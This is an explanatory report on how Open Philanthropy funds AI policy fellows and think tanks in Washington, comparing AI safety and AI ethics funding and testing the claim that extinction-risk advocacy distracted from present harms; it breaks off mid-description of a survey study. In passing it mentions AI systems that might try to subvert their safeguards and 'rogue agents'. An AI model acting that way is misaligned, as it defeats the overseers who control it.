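# Philanthropic funding and AI policy in Washington: the dispute over Open Philanthropy's influence

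## What did Politico report about privately funded AI fellows in Washington?

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is an American grantmaker that supports work on global health, animal welfare, pandemics and artificial intelligence. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, pays for most of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. Both organizations have close ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. EA has put much of its effort into reducing existential risk from AI, the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe.

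People who do research and policy work on severe or catastrophic risks from advanced AI call their field AI safety. Other researchers and advocates work on AI ethics, which covers harms that AI causes now, such as bias, surveillance, labour abuses and loss of privacy. Some of them make what is called the distraction argument, that focusing on extinction takes attention away from those harms.

On 13 October 2023, Politico published Brendan Bordelon's article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy money was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows, specialists working temporarily in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had helped to launch, placed the fellows.

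### Where the fellows worked

The most important placements were in the Senate, where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, was running Congress's inquiry into AI rules with help from Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), Fortune's summary of the article, reports that each of these three senators had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed requiring companies to get a government license to develop the most advanced models. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

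When Open Philanthropy advertised the first round of fellowships in 2021, it told congressional applicants to expect to research technology policy, brief members and colleagues, prepare for hearings, build coalitions and draft legislation. The funder's own description therefore supports critics' claim that fellows may help write law. Heinrich's first fellow, a physicist who had worked at the chipmaker Nvidia, supported the senator's technology and energy portfolio and the Senate AI Caucus.

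Open Philanthropy's own pages support this part of the story, but they count against Lazzaro's summary that the organisation "covertly" wields influence. In the summer of 2022, more than a year before the article, Open Philanthropy posted the names, biographies and host offices of its first fifteen fellows, including Heinrich, though few people in Washington may have read the page.

The further claim, about what the placements achieved, is an inference. Bordelon wrote of a "powerful influence network" pushing Washington towards long-term risks, "a focus critics fear will divert Congress" from more immediate rules for tech firms. Lazzaro's list of placements doesn't tie any fellow to a particular clause, hearing or memo, and outsiders seldom see such links. Two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*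 reported that Senator Jim Banks's office gave no answer when a reporter asked whether a Horizon fellow he had hosted had helped to shape his bill on chip exports.

### How a fellowship works

Horizon recruits through an open call. Applicants for the 2027 cohort answer written questions, are interviewed, supply references and do a short paid work test, according to the call reprinted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Those selected spend January to March in part-time remote training on how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo, then meet policy people over a weekend in Washington.

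Fellows then decide which offices to approach, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and coaches them for interviews. Each office decides whether to take a fellow. Once a placement begins, Horizon pays the salary, which for 2027 is $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for a new senior grade. Junior fellows can go only to think tanks. A first term lasts six or twelve months, and a fellow can stay for up to two years in total.

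The host supervises and directs the work. On paper, an office gets a full-time specialist free of charge, and Horizon has no say in the daily tasks. If the money does buy influence, it more likely does so earlier, when Horizon chooses the fellows, sets the curriculum and makes the introductions. In the first round, a placement could be extended only if Open Philanthropy, the funder, agreed along with the fellow and the host.

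Lazzaro and the Washington Examiner both cite the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the law that lets a nonprofit pay people who work in Congress or the executive branch. The Act fits only part of the programme. It governs assignments between federal agencies and states, universities and certain nonprofits. Its definition of a federal agency, in section 3371 of title 5 of the US Code, covers executive departments, the courts and legislative bodies such as the Library of Congress, but does not mention the offices of senators and representatives, or congressional committees.

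Each chamber of Congress has its own rules for fellows paid by outside sponsors. Senate Rule 41 requires supervisors to report to the Ethics Committee anyone who works for their office for more than four weeks on outside pay, including who pays them and how much. The House Ethics Manual allows outside sponsors to pay fellows but bars duties that would benefit the sponsor, directly or indirectly, beyond broadening the fellow's knowledge. It is unclear how that test applies to a sponsor like Horizon, which would make no money from a bill on catastrophic AI risk but whose largest early donor might have wanted such a bill.

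### From a grant to an institute

The idea came from Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who helped start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that Open Philanthropy also funded. He recalls in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that while hiring there in 2019, he kept meeting people who knew the technology well but had no policy experience. He found it safer to hire policy people and teach them some AI. He had never run a nonprofit and had no charity to receive donations, so Open Philanthropy agreed to house the project for a trial round. He says he ran it independently.

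That round cost $2,869,940, or about $191,000 a fellow, according to Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*. The sum covered grants to the fellows and some of their hosts, and other programme costs. Of the fifteen fellows, ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity; ten went to think tanks, three to executive agencies and two to Congress.

Horizon became a separate organisation in 2022. Its tax returns, as compiled in Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, show how it grew:

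| Year | Revenue | Spending | Assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11.94 million | $0.22 million | $11.81 million |
| 2023 | $4.35 million | $4.21 million | $11.90 million |
| 2024 | $13.09 million | $5.24 million | $20.02 million |

Horizon reported $11,937,990 in revenue for 2022. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on the funders' tax filings, lists $11,837,990 from Good Ventures and $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. These add up to exactly the revenue Horizon reported, although Grantable dates the larger grant to 2023. All of Horizon's first-year income apparently came from Open Philanthropy and its main funder, and the Good Ventures grant alone would have covered all of Horizon's spending through 2024.

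Horizon describes its donors as many and varied, which is fair as a count of donors. When the Chronicle of Philanthropy asked in November 2023, the supporters other than Open Philanthropy included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation, but the Amado foundation gave $10,000 that year. Politico's description of the fellows as funded by Open Philanthropy was reasonable in 2023, even though the money by then passed through Horizon.

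Horizon's current donors are harder to identify. In 2024, the National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable together gave Horizon $10.9 million, equal to more than four fifths of its revenue that year. Both manage donor-advised funds, which let people give without being named in public records, so the money may come from new donors or earlier ones.

The programme has grown a good deal. By July 2026 the Horizon Institute for Public Service counted more than 100 fellows and alumni, and it reported in a job advert that its latest round drew well over 1,000 applications.

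### Whether Horizon selects for belief

Critics suspect the programme of picking people who already share its funder's worries, and there is some evidence for this. The 2021 call was for people with an interest in, experience with or expertise on "the long-term societal impacts of AI, biosecurity, and related emerging technologies", and Open Philanthropy said it wanted to help "individuals interested in our priority areas" try out policy work. According to an August 2022 document about the fellowship, the programme again welcomed applicants who shared the funder's interests, but also valued ideological diversity.

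People can be interested in a subject without holding a particular view of it, but this interest still affects who applies. Someone who thinks police use of facial recognition is the urgent problem in AI could read the word "long-term" and look elsewhere, without anyone screening them out.

Horizon and Open Philanthropy both deny screening for beliefs. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its fellows "span the ideological spectrum", and Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want the fellowship to produce specific policy outcomes. A person close to the institute who has socialised with the fellows said that some are sceptical of effective altruism and of export controls on chips. That account is weak evidence because it comes from an unnamed friend of the institute. The essays that some fellows have published against the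 apocalyptic view of AI are stronger evidence.

The biographies of the first class are better evidence of the fellows' views than either side's assurances. Three of the fifteen list institutes devoted to existential or long-term risk: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Center on Long-Term Risk. Three others had a background in AI ethics. Krystal Jackson had organised for Data for Black Lives and worked on a Census Bureau project about bias and AI. Michael Yang had studied algorithmic fairness and went to the Center for Democracy and Technology to work on equity in civic technology. Julia Pan had researched AI ethics and governance at the Berkman Klein Center before joining a Senate Commerce subcommittee. A programme that admitted only believers in AI doom would probably not have chosen this group. But a CV is a poor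 guide to what someone believes, and these fifteen come from a single year, so they can't show what later classes think.

Defenders also point to party balance. By late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, lists Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer in Donald Trump's first administration, as a board member. This is evidence against partisanship, but it doesn't show whether Horizon favors people who put catastrophic risk first, because a Republican worried about China and a Democrat worried about corporate power can both do that.

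### The shortage of technical staff

Zwetsloot's main defence is that government can't do its job without such people. He wrote to the Chronicle that it struggles because of "its lack of access to talent and independent expertise". Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors, reports that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs go into government and quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI. Government hires slowly and pays far less than AI companies do.

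There is good evidence that congressional offices want the help. Before Horizon existed, 100 offices expressed interest in 30 congressional fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society. In 2020, fellows of TechCongress, another placement programme, received seven offers each. Open Philanthropy cited both figures in its 2021 call. However, the figures measure demand for free help, and an office that pays nothing for a fellow has little reason to turn one away.

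The shortage explains why senators accept fellows, but it doesn't settle who should pay for them. Zwetsloot acknowledged to the Chronicle that fellowships are not a long-term solution and said that government needs this capacity in-house permanently. Horizon says that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy and government roles. Its supporters see this as the shortage easing, while the Washington Examiner read it as a sign that Horizon's influence outlasts the fellowship.

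### Fellows with other sponsors

In December 2023 Politico reported on a second group of Senate fellows, this time with AI companies among the sponsors. AAAS had assembled the group that summer as a "rapid response" class in AI. Wagstaff (2026), who advised Senator Mark Kelly, had a panel interview on 15 August, received a job offer on 18 August and flew to Washington on 30 August. More than 130 scientists and engineers applied, Knowledgespeak reported. Six were placed with Senators Kelly, Bill Cassidy, Ron Wyden, Heinrich and Rounds and the Senate Banking Committee, according to Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023).

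Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money, according to an AAAS figure cited in *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*, Asia Business Daily's account of the Politico report. Other foundations, nonprofits and individuals gave the rest. Politico considered the corporate share high for AAAS, which pays for most of its technology fellowships with federal or foundation money. Google and OpenAI had never funded an AAAS technology fellowship before.

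A company that pays for an adviser on AI law has a more obvious stake in the result than a foundation does. Horizon says it takes no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs, though its main early backer had ties to companies. Heinrich and Rounds hosted fellows from both programmes. If fellows do bring their sponsors' views with them, both offices were exposed to the views of a philanthropist worried about catastrophe and of companies with products to sell.

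TechCongress has placed technologists on Capitol Hill since 2015 and planned to place 24 in 2023 alone (TechCongress, *Announcing our June 2023 Fellows' Placements*, 2023). One of them worked on AI research and standards for the majority staff of a House Science subcommittee. Another handled AI, semiconductors and privacy for the minority staff of Senate Commerce, and a third covered AI use and ethics for Representative Jamaal Bowman (TechCongress, *Where They're Serving*). Politico also lists Horizon fellows at House Science and Senate Commerce, so in each committee a Horizon fellow was one of several outside specialists.

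These programmes are an imperfect comparison group because they draw on some of the same people and money. One of the AAAS fellows came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, where a member of Open Philanthropy's first class had also been a fellow. Horizon has also given about $150,000 to AAAS and $240,000 to TechCongress, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Counting only Horizon fellows may therefore understate the reach of Open Philanthropy's money.

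## How does funding for AI safety compare with funding for AI ethics and for industry politics?

Horizon's grants are a small part of what donors have put into AI safety. Nobody publishes an official total for the field, and estimates range from about $500 million to almost $3 billion, largely because people count different things.

### Weiss-Blatt's tallies

The best-known estimates are by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology and regards the fear of AI catastrophe as a panic. In December 2023 she put EA funding for organisations concerned with existential risk from AI at about half a billion dollars. By November 2025 her estimate was more than $1 billion, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. In October 2026 she put it at $2.879 billion and attributed about $2.034 billion of that to Coefficient Giving.

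A single gift from 2021 is enough to explain the first increase in these figures, which appear to show funding doubling in two years and then nearly tripling in one. In a post on X, saved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt wrote that two earlier summaries, of $500 million and $883 million, had left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Adding it brings the totals to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. FLI got the money from a cryptocurrency donation in 2021, as Weiss-Blatt notes in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, two years before her first tally.

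She had good reason to include FLI's $665 million, since a group with that much in reserve can hire and plan in ways that others can't. But FLI can hold the money for years and spend a little at a time, so the sum should be counted among the field's assets. Including it in the field's spending inflates the total.

The October 2026 total is harder to interpret because it adds together four kinds of money:

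- Past grants, which donors have already made.
- Transfers of capital from one body to another. If the second body later makes grants out of that capital, the same dollars can enter the total twice.
- Recommendations, which are Coefficient Giving's advice to donors. A donor may decline, or may report the gift under their own name.
- Projected commitments, which are forecasts.

All four say something about how much weight a funder carries, but their sum isn't an amount that anyone has spent.

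Weiss-Blatt also defines the field broadly. Her map of it includes hundreds of separate entities, from university labs to blogs, which according to Roytburg share similar language but don't necessarily coordinate. But her count probably misses some funding, because some donors give anonymously, including whoever paid for most of Horizon's work in 2024. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave a looser figure of "hundreds of millions" from wealthy tech donors over a decade, for nonprofits and grants that pressed elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. That is closer to Weiss-Blatt's first figure than to her latest.

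### What Coefficient Giving reports

Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Berger (2026), writes in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that the organisation directed more than $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, over 50% more than the year before. More than $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the organisation is on track to give $2 billion in 2026 and has given $7 billion in all.

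These totals don't show how much went to AI, but they put an upper limit on it. About half of the 2026 money is a $1 billion allocation to health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Coefficient Giving calls this a one-off surge. About $1 billion remains for AI, farm animal welfare, biosecurity and everything else. Weiss-Blatt's October total includes more than $1 billion for 2026, and Coefficient Giving could supply that much only by spending all the remaining money on AI.

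Weiss-Blatt attributes $2.034 billion in AI funding to Coefficient Giving, which would be 29% of the $7 billion it has given in total. Part of her figure is still a forecast, so the true share is probably lower. AI is a large programme at Coefficient Giving, but most of its money has gone to other causes.

### The argument that AI safety is underfunded

Open Philanthropy argued in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published a month before it became Coefficient Giving, that the field has too little money. Climate philanthropy came to between $9 billion and $15 billion in 2023, which the article estimates was about 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024.

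Dividing the climate figure by 20 gives between $450 million and $750 million for AI safety in 2024. The upper end looks too high. By Berger's account, Open Philanthropy's giving to all causes rose by more than half to pass $1 billion in 2025, which implies about $670 million in 2024. Open Philanthropy's article describes itself and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy, and it seems unlikely that the whole field received more than its dominant funder gave to all causes. If the true figure was lower, climate received more than 20 times as much as AI safety, which would strengthen Open Philanthropy's argument.

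The comparison persuades only readers who already think the risks are similar in size. An AI ethics advocate could use the same method, with an even more lopsided ratio, to show that work on bias and surveillance is badly underfunded. The article is also an appeal to potential donors who can give at least $250,000 a year.

Open Philanthropy also claims, for three reasons, that outside donors can often find grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grant in the field. First, Good Ventures declines some grants that Open Philanthropy's staff like, including some to conservative policy groups. Second, many grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source, so a dollar from a new donor can let them accept another from Good Ventures. Third, a single dominant funder has blind spots. Open Philanthropy says it was slow to see that technical safety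 research had become more worthwhile, and that it was glad another fund had moved first. Critics of Open Philanthropy's influence would accept much of this, since they too object to how much depends on one donor.

### Foundation money for AI ethics

AI ethics has no single donor of that size. On 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Open Society, had committed more than $200 million to AI in the public interest. The aims included protecting democracy and rights, helping workers through changes caused by AI, and making AI companies more accountable. In October 2025, Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations, pledged $500 million over five years. Six foundations belong to both groups, so the pledges may overlap.

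Neither pledge is only for AI ethics as researchers in that field would define it. Humanity AI, for instance, also covers education and the arts, and some of its money will go to projects that have little to do with bias or surveillance. But the pledges leave out foundations that joined neither group.

Individual grants show the difference in scale more clearly. The Distributed AI Research Institute, one of the best-known organisations in AI ethics, started with $3.7 million from several foundations when the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded it in 2021. In November 2025 Coefficient Giving awarded $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control even if they try to subvert their safeguards. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Redwood was already established and Gebru's institute was new.

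Philanthropy also provides only part of the money on both sides. Universities pay the salaries of professors who study algorithmic fairness, and these don't appear in foundations' accounts. The US National Science Foundation and Amazon agreed in 2019 to put $20 million into research on fairness in AI over three years. In AI safety, the British government gave £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and the large AI companies employ their own safety teams. Including all this money might change the comparison considerably, but nobody has a reliable way to divide company and university payrolls between safety and ethics.

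### The same sums on a yearly basis

Humanity AI's pledge works out to $100 million a year. The 2023 pledge had no common schedule, but spread over five years it would add about $40 million a year, assuming the two pledges don't overlap. The table compares these amounts with three versions of the safety total, assuming that Weiss-Blatt's first tally covers ten years and her latest covers twelve.

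| AI safety money counted | Per year | Ratio to $100 million for ethics | Ratio to $140 million for ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss-Blatt, December 2023 ($500 million) | $50 million | 0.5 to 1 | 0.4 to 1 |
| Weiss-Blatt, October 2026 ($2.879 billion) | $240 million | 2.4 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| All philanthropy in 2024, implied by Coefficient Giving | $450–750 million | 4.5–7.5 to 1 | 3.2–5.4 to 1 |

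Depending on the row of the table, AI safety gets half as much funding as AI ethics or more than seven times as much. The funder's own comparison produces the largest ratio. The totals from Weiss-Blatt, a critic, produce smaller ratios because they include early years when the field was tiny, and averaging over many years hides how fast it grew.

The bottom row matches time periods most fairly because it compares one recent year's funding with pledges that foundations are paying now. Its lower end is more believable, for the reason given above. Even so, it probably exaggerates the gap because it compares every safety donor with only a couple of coalitions. Foundations very likely give more to AI safety than to AI ethics, perhaps several times more, but the exact multiple depends on what is counted.

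### Lobbying

Defenders of AI safety funding often say that far more money is on the industry's side. Lobbying disclosures support this if the count is broad. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, found that more than 450 organisations lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023 and spent a total of $957 million on lobbying that year. That total covers their lobbying on every subject, so a bank that mentioned AI once in a filing about payments would add its whole lobbying budget.

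Counting only companies whose main business is AI, on the other hand, understates the industry's lobbying on AI. OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024 and Anthropic $720,000, together less than half of what Horizon spent that year. But the biggest companies with a stake in AI rules are older and also lobby on other issues. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, and its filings don't show how much of that concerned AI. The industry's total spending on AI lobbying is somewhere between the two counts, and disclosure rules don't require companies to report it separately.

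Lobbying money and grant money also pay for different things. A company can pay a lobbyist to ask a senator to vote against a bill, but American law limits how much lobbying a charity can do, bars it from campaigning for candidates, and forbids private foundations to earmark grants for lobbying. A foundation can pay for research, training and fellowships, which influence policy more slowly and less directly.

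### Election spending

Super PACs are easier to compare because they must report their spending. These political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the network had spent $28.4 million by mid-October 2026 and had a little over $20 million left.

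Those two figures fall about $50 million short of the launch figure. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI staff revolted, which could explain at most half of the gap. Launch announcements are a poor guide to how much money reaches an election, and the same caution applies to foundations' pledges.

Safety groups and individual donors had put $48 million into races by mid-October, according to an analysis shared with Curi (2026) and reported in *AI safety money floods into political races*. The Guardrails Alliance, a safety group supported by tech workers, had raised $11.7 million between its super PAC and its nonprofit arm. On these figures, the safety side had outspent Leading the Future by a wide margin, although Curi's total includes donations from individuals and the Leading the Future total covers one network's committees.

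Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) says that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors. It counts Anthropic as part of the industry, but Anthropic is also a significant backer of Public First, the main rival network, which supports stronger safeguards. Comparing the $180 million with the safety camp's $48 million may therefore count some of the same money on both sides. Some of the money is also not for elections. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that the money stayed out of elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

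Sledge's analysis of federal records found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against a single candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly higher count, with Public First spending about $15 million for him and Leading the Future more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

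After the November elections, Stan reported the writer Molly White's tally of $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. That averages about $40 million a year from both camps together over the two-year election cycle, well below even the cautious estimate of what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024.

AI super PACs also account for only about 2% of outside spending in American elections. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), which uses filings up to 13 November, shows $3.2 billion of outside spending in general-election races with a declared winner and $777.4 million in primaries. One cryptocurrency super PAC, Defend American Jobs, spent $72.5 million in the general election alone. America PAC, which Elon Musk founded, spent $86.7 million, more than all the AI super PACs combined. Musk also controls a leading AI company, but he set up America PAC to elect Donald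 Trump, and White's total excludes it.

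## Did the money draw Congress and researchers away from present harms?

Donors can spend heavily on AI safety without taking anything from AI ethics. For the distraction argument to hold against Open Philanthropy's money in particular, four things have to be true:

- The money put people and ideas where policymakers would meet them.
- Those people and ideas changed what Congress or the White House worked on, or the wording of a legal text.
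- Attention to present harms fell as a result.
- Measures against those harms would otherwise have got further.

The evidence is strong at the top of this list and gets thinner on the way down.

### Congress's short attention span

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, attended one of the Senate's private AI forums in September 2023. She told Bordelon for *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that the network's focus on speculative harms was almost a caricature of reality. She expected it to steer lawmakers away from the bias, misinformation, threats to copyright and loss of privacy that existing systems already cause.

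Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said Congress gives technology so little time that "we get one shot and then Congress is going to stop paying attention". If he is right, a hearing on extinction takes the place of one that could have dealt with facial recognition.

Jeffrey Hiday, a spokesman for the RAND Corporation, a large think tank that advises the government, replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks while they consider other effects of AI. This is a fair answer about analysts, since RAND can hire more of them, but it doesn't address Venkatasubramanian's point about Congress, because donors can't give Congress more time.

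Some allies of the safety camp also treat present harms and existential risks as competing concerns. In Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, published on 30 December 2023, the economist Samuel Hammond said Washington should work on near-term and existential risks together. He then called questions about racial bias in face recognition a "major distraction".

### Grants to think tanks

Open Philanthropy's grants to Washington think tanks were much larger than its spending on fellows. Bordelon reported these sums and the replies from each organisation:

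| Think tank | Grants | Spokesperson's statement on independence |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | $5.5 million in April 2023 for risks from advanced AI; $10 million in May 2023 for biosecurity | Strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing analysis or outcomes |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | $55 million ahead of its 2019 launch; $42 million in 2021 | CSET has complete discretion over its projects and recommendations |
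| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | Several, including one in 2020 for the researcher Paul Scharre | CNAS takes no institutional positions and accepts money from many sources |

Jason Matheny has led two of these organisations. He was CSET's founding director, then worked in the Biden White House, and by 2023 was RAND's chief executive, with discretion over how to spend both RAND grants.

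The statements on independence mostly concern findings. They may all be accurate, but a donor who pays for work on "potential risks from advanced AI" has already chosen the subject. Bordelon told Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, that Open Philanthropy often asks for little else. He also described a "chilling effect" in which policy experts who thought the evidence for existential risk was weak wouldn't criticise such a generous funder on the record. Bordelon obtained audio of a meeting where some RAND employees had raised their own worries.

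Much of this testimony is anonymous, which makes it hard to check, though people who fear losing a grant have reason to withhold their names. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers, said openly that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed staff to present issues as catastrophic in order to win future Open Philanthropy grants. A spokesperson for the center replied that its work on large-scale biological threats long predated its first Open Philanthropy grant, in 2016. Connell's account is the most direct evidence that the money changed what researchers studied, but it concerns biology, and the center disputes it.

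Some grantees worked on other subjects. A CSET spokesperson pointed to colleagues who emphasised AI's present harms, and Open Philanthropy said it funded many AI policy groups that didn't share its worries about catastrophe.

A later case shows how far the network reached into government, and how easily critics can overstate the donor's part. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Matheny brought Benjamin Buchanan from CSET into the White House, where Buchanan helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China. Georgetown University kept paying his salary, and the federal government reimbursed the university every month. Open Philanthropy had funded the center he came from, but taxpayers paid for his time in government. Buchanan says he followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior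 White House staff. It's also hard to identify a present harm that got less attention because of the policy on chip exports.

### The licensing proposal

In April 2023, the month of RAND's first grant, Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, was circulating a detailed plan for a licensing regime. He emailed it on 19 April to several members of the Omidyar Network, a collection of policy groups founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. He said about 40 congressional staff from both parties had already received it. He told the recipients it was "not a RAND report" and asked them to keep it off the public internet. Hiday confirmed the email and said the document wasn't final.

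The timing looks bad for RAND, but it also makes it unlikely that the grant created the proposal. Alstott had already worked with Matheny in the White House and was circulating a detailed plan before the money could have paid for much research. Open Philanthropy probably influenced policy by giving people who already held these views more staff and a larger platform, rather than by buying a recommendation.

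By September, Senators Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had put licensing into their framework for an AI law. Matheny had recommended it to the House Science Committee, Scharre supported it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to license companies building advanced AI. The senators could have taken the idea from any of them. Blumenthal's spokesperson wouldn't say whether the senator's Horizon fellow was working on the plan, but said Blumenthal made his own decisions.

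### Biden's executive order

The best evidence that grantees changed a legal text concerns the executive order on AI that Biden issued on 30 October 2023. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, mainly for Section 4, which required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests and directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write safety standards. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

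Senator Ted Cruz repeated Politico's findings in a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) released. He added that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee that September. Cruz is partisan and regarded the order as a plan for censorship, and the overlap alone could mean that Alstott recommended what officials already intended. But the overlap and the drafts together make a strong case that RAND helped shape the order.

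Cruz's letter offers much less support for the distraction argument. He accused RAND of working too much on misinformation, one of the present harms on Raji's list. He cited research contracts from the Department of Homeland Security and an April 2024 RAND paper on how generative AI could spread false information. RAND was evidently still studying that problem a year after it took Open Philanthropy's money.

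The order also covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had warned that talk of existential harm diverts legislators' attention, called the order quite comprehensive. An executive order can have any number of sections, so provisions on catastrophic risk didn't have to replace anything. Venkatasubramanian's worry applies better to Congress.

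Most of this influence didn't last. Donald Trump rescinded the order soon after returning to office (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*). The senators' licensing framework never became law. When Trump signed his own AI order in 2026, the White House denied in a fact sheet that it gave the government any power to require licences, according to the unsigned fact-check *The Truth Behind the AI Executive Order*.

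The Trump administration kept the AI Safety Institute, which NIST had set up under Biden's order, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026 the center announced agreements to test some models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, Fortune (2026) reported. The center may be the most durable result of the order, which RAND helped to write.

### What members of Congress attended to

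Senators did talk about catastrophe in 2023, sometimes because of what grantees had told them. Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Mike Rounds, who had a Horizon fellow in his office, told reporters that the thought of AI-assisted biological war kept him up at night.

Representative Ted Lieu gave the most useful evidence about congressional attention because he described which subjects advocates raised with him. At a film screening on Capitol Hill that November, a director at the Future of Life Institute urged him to restrict open-source models. Lieu said afterwards that very few of the groups warning about existential threats asked him to regulate biased facial recognition, though he thought they should. His remark supports the claim that funded advocacy was lopsided, but he was noncommittal about restricting open-source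 models and clearly still had biased facial recognition in mind.

Other members pushed back harder. Valerie Foushee, the senior Democrat on a House Science subcommittee, called existential risks "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction". On 14 December she and five colleagues from both parties, including the full committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to NIST about research money for the new AI Safety Institute. They complained that AI safety findings were "often self-referential" and hadn't benefited from outside criticism, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), a statement from Foushee's office.

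According to Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (26 December), Lucas's spokesperson said that NIST had told committee staff on 2 November that it planned to fund two outside groups, apparently without a competition. Two anonymous sources said that one of them was RAND. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had not decided anything. A Horizon fellow had been working for the same committee, but that didn't stop its leaders from attacking research that Open Philanthropy supported.

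Members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills in 2023 on deepfakes, election interference, workers' rights and privacy technology. These bills are only weak evidence that extinction risk had not crowded out other issues, because introducing a bill takes little effort. A comparison of hearing time and staff hours before and after the fellows arrived would be a better test, but nobody has published one.

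### What the public attended to

The best experiments on distraction studied ordinary people. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online surveys conducted between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants. Study 1 included 3,000 Americans, Study 2 included 3,000 people, half in the United States and half in Britain, and Study 3 included 4,800 Americans.

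One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were, and how serious they would be.

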